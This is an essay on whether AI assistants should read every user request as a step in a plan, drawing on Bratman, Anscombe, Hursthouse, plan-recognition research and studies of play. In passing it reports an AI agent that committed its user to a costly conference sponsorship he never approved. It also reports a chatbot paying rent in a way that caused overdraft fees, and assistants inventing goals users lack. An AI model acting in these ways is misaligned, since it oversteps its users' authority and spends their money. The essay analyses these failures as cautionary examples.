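# The objection that many requests to AI assistants belong to no plan

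## What a plan is, and what the objection says

An AI assistant is a computer system that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or acts on them. Most run on large language models, programs trained on enormous collections of text to produce text. People use assistants to fix code and draft letters, but also to settle bets and pass the time. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study of such systems, treats them as agents that achieve goals their users specify, unlike calculators or translators, which do a job in a predetermined way. Its example is a user who asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for the evening.

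A request like that leaves out details the assistant needs to make a useful booking, such as how many people are coming and how late is too late. One proposal for how to fill them in comes from the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something on purpose. On this proposal (call it the plan model), each request is a step in a plan the user already has, and the assistant helps by working out that plan and serving it. The objection is that people often ask for things without having a plan, because they are curious, playing, or bored, or because they want to find out what they want. An assistant that always looked for a plan would assume people have goals that they do not have.

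The strength of the objection depends a lot on what counts as a plan. People use the word loosely in everyday speech, but philosophers have a fairly exact account of plans.

### Bratman's planning theory

The Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman developed the planning theory of intention in papers of the early 1980s and then in a book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He was arguing against the view that an intention consists only of desires and beliefs. On that view, when someone raises an arm to signal for a cab, the intention is just the desire for a cab and the belief that a raised arm will bring one, rightly related to the action.

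Bratman starts instead with intentions for the future, where a person has settled on doing something but is not yet doing it. His usual example is his own trip home, described most fully in *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994). He is away at a hotel and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. That intention leaves open when to leave the hotel and how to get to the airport, and it has to mesh with his spouse's plans for meeting him when he lands. Bratman calls such a plan partial, and he fills it in by stages as Sunday gets nearer.

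Leaving the details for later is usually sensible. Bratman, Israel and Pollack point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) that people cannot foresee how the world will change, so very detailed plans about the far future are often not worth making. In their example, someone decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but puts off deciding which route to take and which credit card to use.

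A person filling in a plan has to meet two demands. The first is consistency, so the person's plans must fit with each other and with what the person believes. The second is means-end coherence, which requires deciding on the means in time. Bratman does not need to know on Friday how he will reach the airport. But if he still has not decided by the last moment he could leave the hotel, his plan becomes incoherent, because it includes the flight but no way to catch it.

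On Sunday the two demands work together. Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to get to the airport, and only things that bear on that question are worth considering. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing its price or comfort with anything else. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and only now do his ordinary wants matter, as he weighs speed and convenience against cost. If he decides on a cab at six, he will normally try to take one then, and if he misses the first he will look for another.

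Bratman discusses another feature of plans, stability, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). People do not keep reconsidering their plans. Suppose someone has chosen the theater over a piano concert, and at the door the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering the choice would take time, and other arrangements may already depend on it, so it can be reasonable to buy the ticket even if a fresh comparison would have favored the concert. Keeping to a plan is only a default, though, and someone who discovers that the plan has become impossible has to think again.

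Bratman gives two reasons for planning ahead instead of deciding everything when the moment comes. Thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. For example, his spouse can meet his plane only if he has settled which plane he will take.

Desires do neither job well. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman notes that he can, without being irrational, want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that he cannot do both, but intending both would be irrational. A desire also does not settle by itself what a person will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives the example of a person who wants clean teeth and believes that getting them takes a trip to the dentist, but who will not set off until they intend to go.

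The demands are norms as well as descriptions of how people usually behave. According to a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman thinks that someone who disregards them reasons incompetently about what to do. A structured plan, then, is a set of intentions in which some steps serve others, and which the person holds to the standards of consistency and of settling the means in time. Bratman claims that intentions are typically elements of such plans, though he hesitates over spontaneous acts such as catching a ball.

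### How plans could fill in "what the user wants"

AI researchers took up the theory early. Bratman, Israel and Pollack used it to design a way for machines to reason, in which the machine adopts plans that reduce the number of options it has to think about. Designs of this kind are called belief-desire-intention architectures, and people still work on them. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, asks when a machine built that way should drop a commitment. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies Bratman's account to the legal question of who should answer for harm that a person and an AI agent cause together. The plan model instead applies the theory to the user, whose plans the assistant has to understand.

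The reason for wanting such a thing comes from work on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act as the people they work for would want. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He calls this property intent alignment in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. An assistant that buys someone apples because it wrongly believes they prefer apples to oranges still counts as aligned.

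Christiano thinks the weak spot in the definition is the phrase "what H wants", where H is the human. He calls it even more problematic than "trying", and he expects that nobody will be able to build a system that meets the definition until somebody clarifies the phrase.

The most literal reading is that the user wants whatever the words of the request ask for. Developers already reject this reading. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, contrasts helpfulness with "naive instruction-following" and asks for care for people's "deep interests and intentions". Another reading is that the user wants whatever would satisfy the most or the strongest of their desires. But desires conflict, as with the basketball and the paper, and a list of them does not show which ones the person has decided to act on.

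Plans look better suited to the job, because a plan is what a person has left after settling at least some of those conflicts. Suppose that Bratman, on the same trip, asks an assistant how to get to the airport on Sunday. An assistant that knew only his question could list every form of transport, but one that knew his plan could leave out the afternoon limousine, since he is seeing his friend. It could also tell what he has already decided. He hasn't chosen between a cab and a bus, so a comparison of fares would be welcome, but he has decided to go home, and an assistant that questioned this would be a nuisance. If the cab failed to come, the assistant could suggest another without waiting for a new request, because the cab was only a means. On this reading, "what the user wants" means whatever fits the user's plan and moves it forward.

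Users rarely state their plans, so the assistant has to infer them from what users say and do. Researchers call this inference plan recognition.

### Immediate aim, further end, structured plan

The word "goal" covers three things that the plan model can make hard to tell apart.

The immediate aim of a request is what the user asks for, such as an answer, a poem or a changed file. It is hard to make sense of a request that has no immediate aim.

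A further end is something the person means the request to serve beyond its immediate aim. Philosophers similarly distinguish doing something intentionally from the intention with which one does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) gives the example of its own writer, who is typing with the further intention of producing an introductory sentence. But people also do things intentionally for no particular reason. And if a person does one thing in order to do another, and that in order to do a third, the chain has to stop at something they do for its own sake. So a deliberate request need not serve any further end.

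A person can also have a further end without having a structured plan. Somebody might ask for a dumpling recipe because they would like to cook more at some point. The recipe serves that end, but the person has not settled on anything. Bratman's demand for means-end coherence suggests a rough test, though he does not offer it as one. On this test, a request belongs to a plan if its failure would leave the person with a gap to fill. If no cab turns up on Sunday, Bratman must find another way to the airport or give up the flight to avoid being irrational. If the dumpling recipe is no good, the would-be cook can forget about it without having to change anything else that week.

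A planned request is a step in a structured plan the person already has. An unplanned request has an immediate aim but is not part of such a plan. A person can still ask an unplanned question on purpose and care a great deal about the answer.

Four requests show how the three things come apart.

"How far away is the Moon?" Imagine someone who has just looked up on the walk home and wondered. The immediate aim is a distance. There need be no further end, since the person wanted to know and now knows. There is no structured plan. (A pupil building a scale model for Monday's class could type exactly the same words, and that request would have all three. The words alone do not settle it.)

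Next, somebody asks for a sea shanty about a toaster. The immediate aim is a shanty, preferably a funny one. There may be a slight further end, such as a laugh or something to send to a friend, though one could argue that the laugh is just part of enjoying the shanty. Either way, there is no structured plan, so if the shanty turns out badly, the person has no gap in a plan to fill.

"Talk to me about Byzantium" is harder to place. Its immediate aim, some talk about Byzantium, is so vague that dozens of quite different replies would meet it. The person may have no further end in mind yet, and may be waiting to see whether the emperors or the mosaics interest them. If so, there is no structured plan, at least at the start. This is an exploratory request, which helps the user find out what they want or what there is to want. Exploratory requests can still be part of a plan. A student who has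 to choose a dissertation topic by June, and has set aside this week for looking around, could open with the same sentence.

The last request, for a Friday train to the city where the person has a job interview, involves an immediate aim, a further end and a structured plan. The immediate aim is to find a train. The further end is to be at the interview on time, and beyond that to get the job. There is a structured plan because the person has settled on going to the interview, the journey serves that, and the rest of Friday has to fit around it. If a meeting at work ends at ten and the interview starts at two, the train has to leave after ten and arrive early enough for the person to cross the city by two. The cheapest train that day may fit the wording of the request but be useless to the person if it runs outside those hours.

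### The objection, step by step

The train is the kind of case that makes the plan model attractive. The objection starts from the other three, and it runs like this:

1. The plan model finds what would help a user by finding the request's place in the user's plan.
2. Many requests have no such place.
3. A model that must find a place will invent one.

So the plan model misleads assistants about many requests.

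The opening premise describes how the plan model works, which the airport case illustrated. Everything the assistant gained there, from dropping the limousine to finding a second cab, came from knowing how the question fit with Bratman's other intentions.

The claim that many requests have no place in a plan is about people and about quantity, so a handful of examples cannot establish it. The examples of the Moon, the toaster and Byzantium show that unplanned requests are possible, but not whether they make up half of what assistants receive or one in a hundred. How much the objection matters in practice depends on that share.

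The remaining premise is about assistants, which might make the mistake because they know of so many possible plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack distinguish the plans an agent has adopted from plans as recipes, which are ways of bringing something about that the agent merely knows of. A language model has learned a huge number of recipes from its training text. Asking for the distance to the Moon, for example, could be a step in doing a school project, writing a science-fiction novel, preparing a pub quiz or buying a telescope. Almost any request fits some recipe, so an assistant that looks for a plan in which the question would make sense will nearly always find one. But the fit is no evidence that this user has adopted that plan. An assistant that acts as if the user had adopted it is guilty of goal imputation, which means crediting a user with a goal on insufficient evidence and acting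 on it.

If an assistant imagined a goal behind each of these requests, the person who wondered about the Moon might get the distance, then a paragraph on choosing a first telescope. The one who wanted a shanty might first have to say what the occasion is and who will be singing. The one who asked about Byzantium might receive a twelve-week reading schedule. These invented cases are fairly harmless, but the mistake would matter more with an assistant that can also spend money or send messages on the user's behalf, since it could act on the imagined goal before the user had a chance to correct it.

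The conclusion depends on both the claim about people and the claim about assistants. If nearly every request belonged to a plan, an assistant that always found one would rarely go wrong. And if assistants did not assign plans to requests that had none, it would not much matter how many such requests there were. The conclusion concerns only the plan model as a guide for assistants, so it could be true even if Bratman is right about how people plan.

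Both claims are empirical, so the following sections test them against evidence. Thinking about the concept of a plan will not show how often people ask about the Moon on a whim, or what an assistant does when they do.

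## The case for reading every request as part of a plan

The plan model is much older than assistants built on language models. From the mid-1970s, most researchers working on dialogue programs thought that a hearer understands an utterance by finding its place in the speaker's plan. Their reason was practical, since people constantly answer questions that others only imply, and a program that cannot do this is not much help.

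### The station clerk

A traveller at a railway station's information desk asks, "When does the train to Montreal leave?" The clerk answers, "Three fifteen, from platform seven." The traveller did not ask about the platform, but the clerk mentions it because someone who asks that question at a station probably means to catch the train and will need to find it.

In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), Perrault and Allen described a program that simulated a clerk at a station information desk. It took simple English sentences and worked out whether the speaker was, for example, requesting something or passing on information. They chose a station because the exchanges there are short and passengers have only a few goals. In their theory, every action has effects, as well as preconditions that must hold before anyone can do it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from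 the present situation to a goal. Asking a question is also an action, and if all goes well, its effect is that the asker knows the answer.

A hearer who wants to help can reason backwards through such a plan:

1. **Utterance.** The clerk hears a question about a departure time. One of the rules in Perrault and Allen's theory is that if people want to do something, they plausibly want its effects. So the traveller wants to know the time.
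2. **Candidate plans.** The clerk looks for plans in which knowing the time would be useful. A passenger has to know it to be on the platform before the train goes. So does someone who is seeing a friend off. Someone who has come to meet a friend would more likely ask about arrivals.
3. **Obstacles.** In research on plan recognition, an obstacle is a part of the plan that the speaker cannot manage alone but the hearer can. The traveller can walk to the platform without help, but not without knowing which one it is. If he is holding a ticket, the clerk need not mention where to buy one.
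4. **Extra information.** The clerk answers the question and then removes the obstacle by naming the platform.

Any of these steps can go wrong. Perrault and Allen say that several rules may apply at once and that none of them guarantees a true conclusion, so their program used rules of thumb to rate how plausible each result was. The right interpretation also depends heavily on the situation. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is normally a request for the time, but a parent leaving a child at the station may ask it only to check that the child knows.

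They also separate what a speaker means the hearer to understand from what the hearer works out unprompted. If someone asks, "Can you tell me the secret?", the hearer might take this as a question about ability, guess that the speaker would like to hear the secret, and decide to be helpful. Or the hearer might see that the speaker intended the question as a request all along. The clerk who names the platform is like the hearer in the first case, because he volunteers the information.

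Volunteering can go too far even when the hearer has guessed the goal correctly. In another of Perrault and Allen's examples, a customer asks a shop clerk where the steaks are and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and decided to fetch them, which could happen even if the customer meant to pick them out themselves. Perrault and Allen consider taking on another person's goal in this way an essential part of being helpful.

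On their account every request belongs to a plan, partly because they define a plan so loosely. Any sequence of actions that leads to a goal counts, and they treat wanting something and intending it as the same, which Bratman does not. So even the person who wonders about the Moon has a plan, which is to ask and thereby to know. That makes the word "every" easy to defend, but it gives an assistant little guidance, because nothing in that plan calls for advice about telescopes. At the station, the clerk had good reason to expect a richer plan, catching a train, and that plan called for the platform number. A defender of the strong position must show that richer plans are common outside stations too.

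Hobbs and Evans (1980) took a step in that direction in *Conversation As Planned Behavior*. They proposed to study conversation in general, not only talk about practical tasks, by asking what goals, plans and beliefs the participants have. They called this a working hypothesis, though perhaps the most promising one available. That suggests a more careful version of the position, in which the assistant should always look for a richer plan, even if there isn't always one.

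### Inverse planning

The early programs could rate one plan as more plausible than another, but a helper also needs to know how much more plausible. Probability theory gives a way to work that out. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used it to model how people understand one another's actions. Planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that will achieve it. Inverse planning starts with an action and looks for the goal behind it. For a message to an assistant, the formula is:

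P(goal | message) ∝ P(message | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the user has a particular goal, given that they sent this message. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The assistant multiplies the two factors on the right for each candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the message arrived. The probability that someone wants to catch a train is high at a station information desk and much lower in a library. An assistant that remembers last week's conversations with a user would start from different probabilities than one that does not.

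P(message | goal) is the probability that someone with that goal would send this message, which depends on how people plan. Baker and colleagues rely on what they call the principle of rationality, the expectation that people plan more or less rationally to achieve their goals, given what they believe. A message counts in favor of a goal if it would be a sensible step towards it, and against the goal if it would be an odd or roundabout step. The user's beliefs matter because a sensible step can look odd to someone who does not share them. For example, a traveller who wrongly thinks that the Montreal train leaves from the other side of town will ask for directions there.

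One common way to make "more or less rationally" exact is to set P(message | goal) proportional to exp(β × U), where U measures how well the message serves the goal and β measures how reliably people choose messages that serve their goals. If β is zero, every message is equally likely whatever the goal, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal from the message. If β is very large, the assistant assumes the user nearly always picks the best message. Real users fall in between, and an assistant that sets β too high will read too much into careless wording.

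Here is the calculation for the station clerk, with invented numbers:

| Candidate goal | Probability before the question | Probability of asking this, given the goal | Product | Probability after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the train | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 86% |
| See a friend off | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.035 | 10% |
| Meet a friend who is arriving | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 4% |

Meeting a friend began as the second most likely goal, but the question counts heavily against it. The clerk still cannot be sure whether the traveller is leaving or seeing someone off, but he does not have to be. Both need the platform, so naming it is useful with a probability of about 96%. This is a real strength of the approach, because the assistant can often help by finding what the likely plans have in common without settling on one of them. (The calculation only shares out probability among the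 goals on the list, so if "no further goal" is not on it, that possibility gets none.)

The evidence behind the formula comes from much simpler settings than conversation. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented the earlier version of the model, which dealt with figures moving around a simple simulated world. The model could infer where a figure was heading and predict what it would do if the surroundings changed. It is reasonable to extend the idea to messages, since a message is also an action. But a figure in a small world has few places to go, whereas a message to a general assistant could serve almost any goal.

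### Plan recognition with language models

For a long time, the main practical problem was that programmers had to write the candidate plans by hand, which is feasible for a railway station but not for life in general. Plan recognition was also slow. In the mid-1990s, one group building a spoken dialogue system decided against general plan recognition because it could not keep up with live speech. A language model can suggest plausible plans behind almost any message within seconds, and several works from 2026 try to use this ability.

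*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) proposes that assistants at work should keep a lasting record of what each person is trying to achieve. In the paper's example, a user who asks for a summary of a report needs one kind if they are preparing for a meeting and another if they are joining a new project. The record would be a graph of linked goals, each described by answers to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. The "why" links a goal to the larger goals it serves, and the "how" links it to smaller ones. The system would mark which goals the user had stated and which it had inferred, and show the user any inferred goal that made a real difference to its response.

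Molinaro and colleagues propose such a system but did not build or test one. They say that users often arrive without a fully formed intention and that exploratory work may need goals that stay provisional. They do not discuss requests that serve no larger goal, perhaps because they consider only goals at work, and their framework has no obvious place for such requests. They grant that not every question matters equally for every goal, but they suggest that a missing answer may show a need for more detail. An assistant that followed this advice could treat an empty "why" as a gap to fill even when the request serves no larger goal.

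*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Dawn, a program built by Stanford researchers that takes screenshots while a person uses a computer. One language model turns the screenshots into plain observations about what the person did. Another looks for observations that repeat or conflict and proposes a motive that would explain them, which the researchers call an insight. The program then does the same with insights from different days. For example, an observation might be that someone writes papers in Overleaf, an online editor, and an insight might be that she prefers it because it makes her feel like a serious academic.

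Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then gave a total of 174 ratings to statements about themselves. Half of the statements were Dawn's insights, and the other half came from an earlier system that mostly produces observations. On a scale from −3 to 3, the insights averaged 1.17 for depth and the observations −0.37. The insights did slightly worse on accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72, but in a sample this small that difference could be chance.

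In a second test, twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent might take for them on 35 tasks. Half of the actions drew on insights about the person, and the rest used only the task. For a student preparing a presentation of her doctoral research, the agent offered an outline when it knew only the task, and practice questions like those her committee might ask when it also had the insights. On a scale of 1 to 7, the actions that drew on insights scored 4.60 for meeting the person's underlying needs, against 3.84 for the others. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is the best evidence among these works that guessing at people's purposes can help them, although most of the ratings were of proposed actions, not completed ones. The agents finished 72% of the actions they tried to carry out, and participants rated the quality of the work a little below neutral.

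Dawn allows for some behavior with no deeper motive, since the model does not have to connect every observation to an insight. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it still reads too much into things. One insight described a participant's evenings cooking with friends as in tension with his research, which left him wondering whether he had a problem. The second test could not show how Dawn handles aimless requests, because Dawn kept only tasks where it predicted that personal help would be worthwhile.

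People can misjudge their own motives, so a high rating for accuracy shows only that a description seemed right to them. Researchers who simulate users know the right answer because they choose the goals, as Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) did in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*. Their motivating example is a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the customer's checking account and triggers overdraft fees.

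The experiments used 500 planning puzzles of five kinds, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each puzzle the simulated user had several goals, and the researchers hid at least one of them from the model. The model saw the remaining goals and the plan the user expected it to follow, and had to name the full set of goals. The researchers tested versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, none of them a leading model of 2026, and many of the Llama and Mistral runs did not finish. Qwen did best, finding 75% of the hidden goals on its best kind of puzzle, but it named exactly the right set in only 56% of cases. Gemma, on its worst kind, found 30% and named exactly the right set in 8% of cases.

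No model asked a question before answering, although the prompts told them to name the goals and so hardly invited one. The researchers then had three of the models ask questions, which a fifth model answered in the role of the user. Gemma's share of fully correct answers on the blocks puzzles rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen did worse on four of the five kinds of puzzle. Both models also added goals that the user did not have more often, Gemma in 33% of its answers, up from 17%, and Qwen in 36%, up from 11%. So a model can add goals that aren't part of the user's plan even when a plan certainly exists and someone is there to answer questions about it.

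The experiment could not test whether a model can recognize that there is nothing more to find. Every simulated user had a hidden goal, so the answer "nothing else" would always have been wrong.

The fourth work, *Acting with AI*, is a legal paper. It proposes that courts consider how far the user and the system were following a shared plan when something went wrong. It sorts uses of AI into three types. In pure tool use, the user controls each step. In collaborative planning, one side sets the aim and the other works out or carries out the steps. In autonomous drift, the system starts pursuing aims that the user never approved. The paper applies this scheme to four incidents and reports no experiment.

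In one of the incidents, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship that would cost him 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay it, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent understood his goal but chose a means that didn't fit his plan. This case supports the plan model, because an agent that had asked what else the man's plans had to fit with, such as his bank balance, would have had a reason to stop, just as Bratman had a reason to rule out the limousine.

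*Acting with AI* comes closest of the four to setting some uses aside. It says that the analysis of shared plans mostly does not apply to pure tool use, such as using a calculator or entering a search query. A use belongs in this group because the user keeps control of each step, whether or not they have a plan. Someone adding up expenses on a calculator for a tax return, for example, has one. The paper therefore leaves open whether a user might have no further goal.

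### What people leave unsaid

The best argument for the position is that people leave most of their purposes unsaid and count on the hearer to infer them, because explaining the purpose of every request would take too long. In Perrault and Allen's theory, speakers know that others can infer their goals, and may intend them to. The traveller at the station leaves out that he wants to catch the train because any competent clerk would know.

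People sometimes leave a purpose unstated because they have not yet put it into words for themselves. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people who listed their own objectives for a decision often left out ones that they later recognized as important. These people could not have told an assistant everything that mattered, even if it had asked.

Choosing to answer only the literal request therefore fails people in ordinary ways. If a driver asks where the nearest service station is, and the hearer knows it has closed for the night, accurate directions would answer the question but waste the driver's time. The chatbot that paid the rent also did what the customer asked. Zhao and colleagues point to students who have ChatGPT complete their homework although they want to learn the subject. An assistant that considers only the request will hinder their learning.

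One mistake is also often more harmful than the other. If the clerk guesses wrong about the traveller, he wastes a few words on a platform number, but if he answers only the question, the traveller may miss the train. This is a reason to look for a plan, even when there may not be one, whenever a wrong guess is easy to ignore. It supports offering a lot of extra information, but not agreeing to sponsor a conference.

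## The case that some requests serve nothing further

Anyone who looks for the plan behind a request assumes that one exists. Philosophers of action have long argued that people can act deliberately for no further purpose. Their examples are doodlers, grieving husbands and people who kick doors, and psychologists have added children at play. None of these people is asking anyone for anything, so applying the examples to requests takes some care.

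### "For no particular reason"

The terms of this discussion come from *Intention* (1957), in which the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it, where the questioner wants the person's reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person did not know they were doing it, or if the movement was involuntary, such as the jerk of a muscle as someone falls asleep.

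Now suppose the person is doodling during a phone call and, when asked why, answers, "For no particular reason." Anscombe thought that the question still applies, so this answer does not show that the doodling is unintentional. Similarly, "None" is a good answer to the question of how much money someone has in her pocket, and it does not show that the question was faulty.

O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, thinks the comparison fails because "none" is an amount of money, but "no reason" is not a reason. Someone who answers "no reason" is correcting the questioner, who assumed there was one, much as "I didn't steal the tarts!" corrects someone who asks why you stole them. O'Brien concludes that Anscombe's test for intentional action is wrong. She still agrees with Anscombe that people can act intentionally for no reason, because a person drumming their fingers on a table knows what they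 are doing and controls it. If anything, O'Brien's version is worse for the plan model. On her view, a questioner who asks what a doodle is for has made a mistake, and so has an assistant that asks what the user means to do with the distance to the Moon.

Other philosophers use the words differently. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* (2008) counts only things people do for a reason as intentional, and classes doodling as merely voluntary. It treats the choice of words as largely a matter of definition, which seems right, since the doodler has no further end whichever word we use.

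Anscombe argued that people can always answer "for no particular reason", but the answer does not always make sense, and sometimes we cannot understand the person who gives it. If a user wanted three quotes for hiring a van in Leeds on the fourteenth, and said it was for no particular reason, most of us would be baffled. An idle question about the Moon is easy to understand, partly because it takes almost no effort to ask.

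Anscombe also argued that "for no particular reason" could not be the only answer people ever gave. If it were, neither the question "Why?" in her sense nor intentional action would exist. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, doubts that she proves this much. Perhaps people in such a world would act intentionally but have no concept of intentional action. Still, Anscombe's argument does not support the claim that most requests are idle, because she treats idle action as possible against a background in which people usually act for reasons.

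People also say they had no reason for doing something when they did have one. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* points out that a man who says he sold his car "because I wanted to" may be telling the questioner to mind his own business. A user who tells an assistant that a question is "just curiosity" may be doing the same.

### Where "in order to" stops

Another argument starts from people who do have reasons. The person who wants the Friday train may want it to get to a job, and want the job in order to live near their sister, but the chain of reasons has to end at something they want for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this point against philosophers who try to explain all intentional action as doing one thing in order to do another.

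The argument proves that people do or want some things for their own sake, but in the train example that thing is a long way from the request. To apply the argument to the Moon question, we have to add that a chain can be very short, which the argument allows. A person can want to know how far away the Moon is and want nothing further from knowing it, in which case the chain ends with the answer.

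A defender of the plan model might hope that everything a person does serves one final end, such as a good life, so that the Moon question serves it too. Anscombe criticized the proof of a single final end that philosophers trace to Aristotle. Even if every chain of purposes ends somewhere, it does not follow that they all end in the same place, just as rivers need not all flow into one sea.

### Acts that express emotion

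Idle acts are mostly trivial, so it is tempting to shrug them off. Rosalind Hursthouse's paper *Arational Actions* (1991) is about acts that can matter a great deal to the people who do them. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, list some of her examples:

- kicking a door out of anger
- jumping up and down for joy
- gouging holes in a picture of someone out of hatred
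- rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief
- covering one's face out of shame, in the dark, where nobody can see it

Like Bratman, Hursthouse opposed the usual account of action in terms of desires and beliefs. She argued that in most cases like those on the list, the person lacks the belief. The angry person wants to kick the door, but doesn't think that kicking it will achieve anything. She rejected the suggestions that they kick it in order to express their anger or for the pleasure of it. Scarantino and Nielsen agree, because people often do such things with no separate wish to express anything and no expectation of enjoying it. Hursthouse allowed for exceptions, such as someone who rumples a child's hair to show love.

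Michael Smith replied that the belief is there. The grieving husband wants to roll around in his wife's clothes, and believes he can do so by doing exactly what he is doing. This saves the usual account, but only by making the end and the means the same, which leaves the plan model no further end to identify. Smith himself found the explanation unsatisfying until he added that the man was grieving.

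Peter Goldie tried to explain such acts by a further desire. In one example, Jane hates Joan and scratches out the eyes in Joan's photograph. Goldie suggested that Jane wishes she could scratch out Joan's own eyes, and imagines doing it, but is too civilized to try. Jane does not intend to act on this wish, and an assistant that took it for her goal would be dangerous. Goldie also admitted that kicking a table has no such symbolic meaning, and he thought Hursthouse was probably right about that case.

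Bennett (2021), in *The Problem of Expressive Action*, gives probably the best defense of the idea that people have reasons for these acts. In Homer's *Iliad*, Achilles drags Hector's body around the walls of Troy out of grief for Patroclus, whom Hector killed. Bennett points out that readers can understand why this horrible act seemed to Achilles the thing to do, which would be odd if emotion had simply taken control of him. He thinks Achilles had a special kind of reason, because the act was powerful enough to do justice to what had happened. But Bennett also holds that such an expressive act is its own end and does not aim at a further one. His account therefore defends reasons against Hursthouse's argument but does not supply the further ends that the plan model needs.

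Scarantino and Nielsen's own theory is more of a threat. They think that emotions have built-in goals, such as getting away from danger for fear and removing an obstacle for anger. On this theory, the person in some of Hursthouse's examples pursues the emotion's goal directly, while in others the person redirects it at something else, as animals do when frustrated or blocked. The person kicking the door would then have a goal of sorts, but the kicking is still a poor candidate for a structured plan. Scarantino and Nielsen borrow the example of a father who is enraged at a dog that attacked his daughter and goes on shooting it long after it is dead. Someone carrying out a plan to kill the dog would stop once it was dead.

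Requests can express emotion too. A football fan whose team has just lost to a dubious penalty might ask for the rudest possible limerick about the referee. An assistant that looked for a plan might instead explain how to complain to the league. A request for a furious letter to a landlord is a harder case, because the user may be letting off steam but may also send the letter later. Unlike kicking a door, a request leaves behind a text that the user can later find a purpose for.

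### Play

Play poses a different problem for the plan model, because players do have goals and sometimes pursue them with great care. The entry on play in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science loosely defines it as willingly taking on burdens that seem unnecessary, for goals particular to the player.

In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether children really do this. They worked with 38 four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum in the United States. One room had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils on the wall, the highest of which a child could reach only by jumping. Another had a box of stickers on the carpet at the center of a winding spiral of dots and tape. Each child fetched something in both rooms, once as a favor and once in play. For the favor, the experimenter pretended to remember that she needed a pencil or some stickers and asked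 the child to help. For play, she said she had paperwork to do and suggested that the child make a game of getting them. Chu and Schulz then counted the children who made the task harder than necessary.

| Task | Made it harder when helping | Made it harder in play |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Pencils | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Both tasks | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

The overall difference is large, though the difference for the pencils alone could be chance. The children in play acted deliberately. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers kept to the spiral. Some made the task harder for themselves. One child went round five times, at one point taking the stickers and putting them back to go round again. Another walked the spiral backwards.

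The researchers put the spiral there for children to use, so the experiment does not show what children would invent on their own. Children may also be more efficient when they are doing something for an adult. Chu and Schulz therefore ran further experiments in which children searched for things they wanted for themselves, such as a ball to roll down a toy ramp. The ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere in a set of twelve. Again, the children made needless effort in play but searched efficiently when they needed the ball. Adults may not differ much, since Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, reports that both adults and children stick with a goal they have chosen even when an easier one is available.

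Inverse planning, the method of reasoning from an action back to its goal, can easily go wrong here. If the only goal on the observer's list is to get the stickers, the spiral looks like a very bad way to do it. A helper who settled on that goal anyway would pick up the box and hand it to the child, which would ruin the game. Once the list includes getting the stickers by way of the spiral, the child's behavior is close to perfect. Children seem to recognize play in roughly this way. In an earlier experiment, Chu and Schulz showed 24 children pairs of characters doing the same job, one efficiently and one not, and asked which was playing. Fourteen children chose the inefficient character all three times, and nine did so twice. (They had to choose one of the two, so this does not show that they always take inefficiency for play.)

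Calling a request unplanned cannot mean that it lacks structure. Suppose a chess player intends to win a rook and has to move their own bishop out of the way first. The player cannot also intend to leave the bishop where it is. Intending to move it meets both of Bratman's demands on a plan, consistency and means-end coherence. Capturing the rook helps to win the game, but the player may have no purpose outside the game.

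The toaster shanty works the same way. It has internal structure, such as verses and a chorus. If the user then asks for a third verse about the crumb tray, the verse belongs to something the user is already making, and if it fails, the song will be incomplete. That request is therefore planned, and the plan model fits it well, since the assistant has to work out what the song needs. The original request for a shanty is unplanned, because the song as a whole has no place in any larger plan, and the assistant goes wrong only when it starts asking what the song is for.

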